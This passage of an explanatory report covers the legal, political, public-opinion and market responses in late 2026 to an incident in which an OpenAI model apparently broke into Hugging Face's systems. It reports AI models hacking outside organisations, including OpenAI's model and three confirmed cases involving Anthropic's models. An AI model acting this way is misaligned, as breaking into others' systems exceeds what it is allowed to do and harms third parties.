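States moved faster than Congress, though several were already in dispute with OpenAI. Florida had sued in June, alleging that the company had hidden ChatGPT's risks (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). By November at least eight states had sued over harm to ChatGPT's users. After the break-in, Pennsylvania joined 14 other states in demanding answers about it from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

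California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state had begun investigating after the attack, which it now called "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that OpenAI is a "public nuisance" because it endangered the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. He also argues that the company misled people about safety. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

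The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta as calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. This is partly true, because Anthropic had confirmed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems three times. But that is hardly reassuring, and a court could still find OpenAI's precautions inadequate.

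If California wins, a judge could restrict how OpenAI tests its models. No law passed since the break-in does this. The case also shows that a state can respond to a serious incident without new legislation. But the case may take years, and models will have changed a great deal by then.

### Promises from Paris and an appeal from the UN

On November 9, six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere among the companies. The companies promised to maintain ways of shutting down their systems, to share alerts about serious incidents, and to allow outside testing "where appropriate".

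Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the agreement for lacking effective enforcement. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. A company could keep every promise and still release a model with serious value flaws. The agreement's shared alerts could still be useful, because OpenAI took about a week to discover that it was responsible for an attack that Hugging Face had already made public.

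It isn't clear how much the break-in contributed to the agreement. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) opens with the benefits of AI and a shared responsibility to protect people, rather than with any particular incident.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a non-binding appeal for countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

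### Did the public become more worried?

Americans were worried about AI in the autumn of 2026, but the polls don't show that the break-in made them more worried. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view and 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Pew's figures in February were 63% and 2%. The two organisations asked similar questions but used different surveys, so comparing them could miss a change of a few points, but would probably reveal a large shift.

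In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, which Roser includes in a comparison of surveys, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This figure can show a change only if someone asked the same question before July. Even then, it would be hard to attribute the change to the break-in, because AI companies were themselves giving dire warnings about their technology in September.

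Opinion may have held steady because most Americans had already made up their minds. The break-in confirmed the beliefs of people who were already worried, and it had little direct effect on anyone else. AP-NORC found that majorities of both parties said AI was developing too fast, so Trump's talk of a hoax a few weeks earlier hadn't reassured most Republicans.

### Did anyone stop using, buying or investing?

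The break-in gave ChatGPT's users little reason to leave, because the product kept working, their data was safe, and the victim was another company. Comparing the number of users just before and after July would best show whether some left anyway, but OpenAI publishes such figures only occasionally.

Businesses don't seem to have cut back on AI in general. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, and use at work is still rising gradually. These figures wouldn't show whether a company had replaced OpenAI with a competitor, and companies rarely announce why they change suppliers.

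Investors were not obviously alarmed either. The Nasdaq index reached a record in October, three months after the break-in. It then fell sharply in early November, but Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. Safety concerns may have contributed indirectly by raising fears of new rules, but they weren't the main worry.

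Release dates changed the most, but only briefly. OpenAI delayed Astra, then released it with extra monitoring, and had released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November. Anthropic paused its riskiest training around the end of August but released new versions of Fable in September and November. OpenAI's two-week pause in training was far shorter than the grounding of the 737 MAX. The comparison is harsh because the agents had killed nobody, but both companies were selling more capable models within four months.
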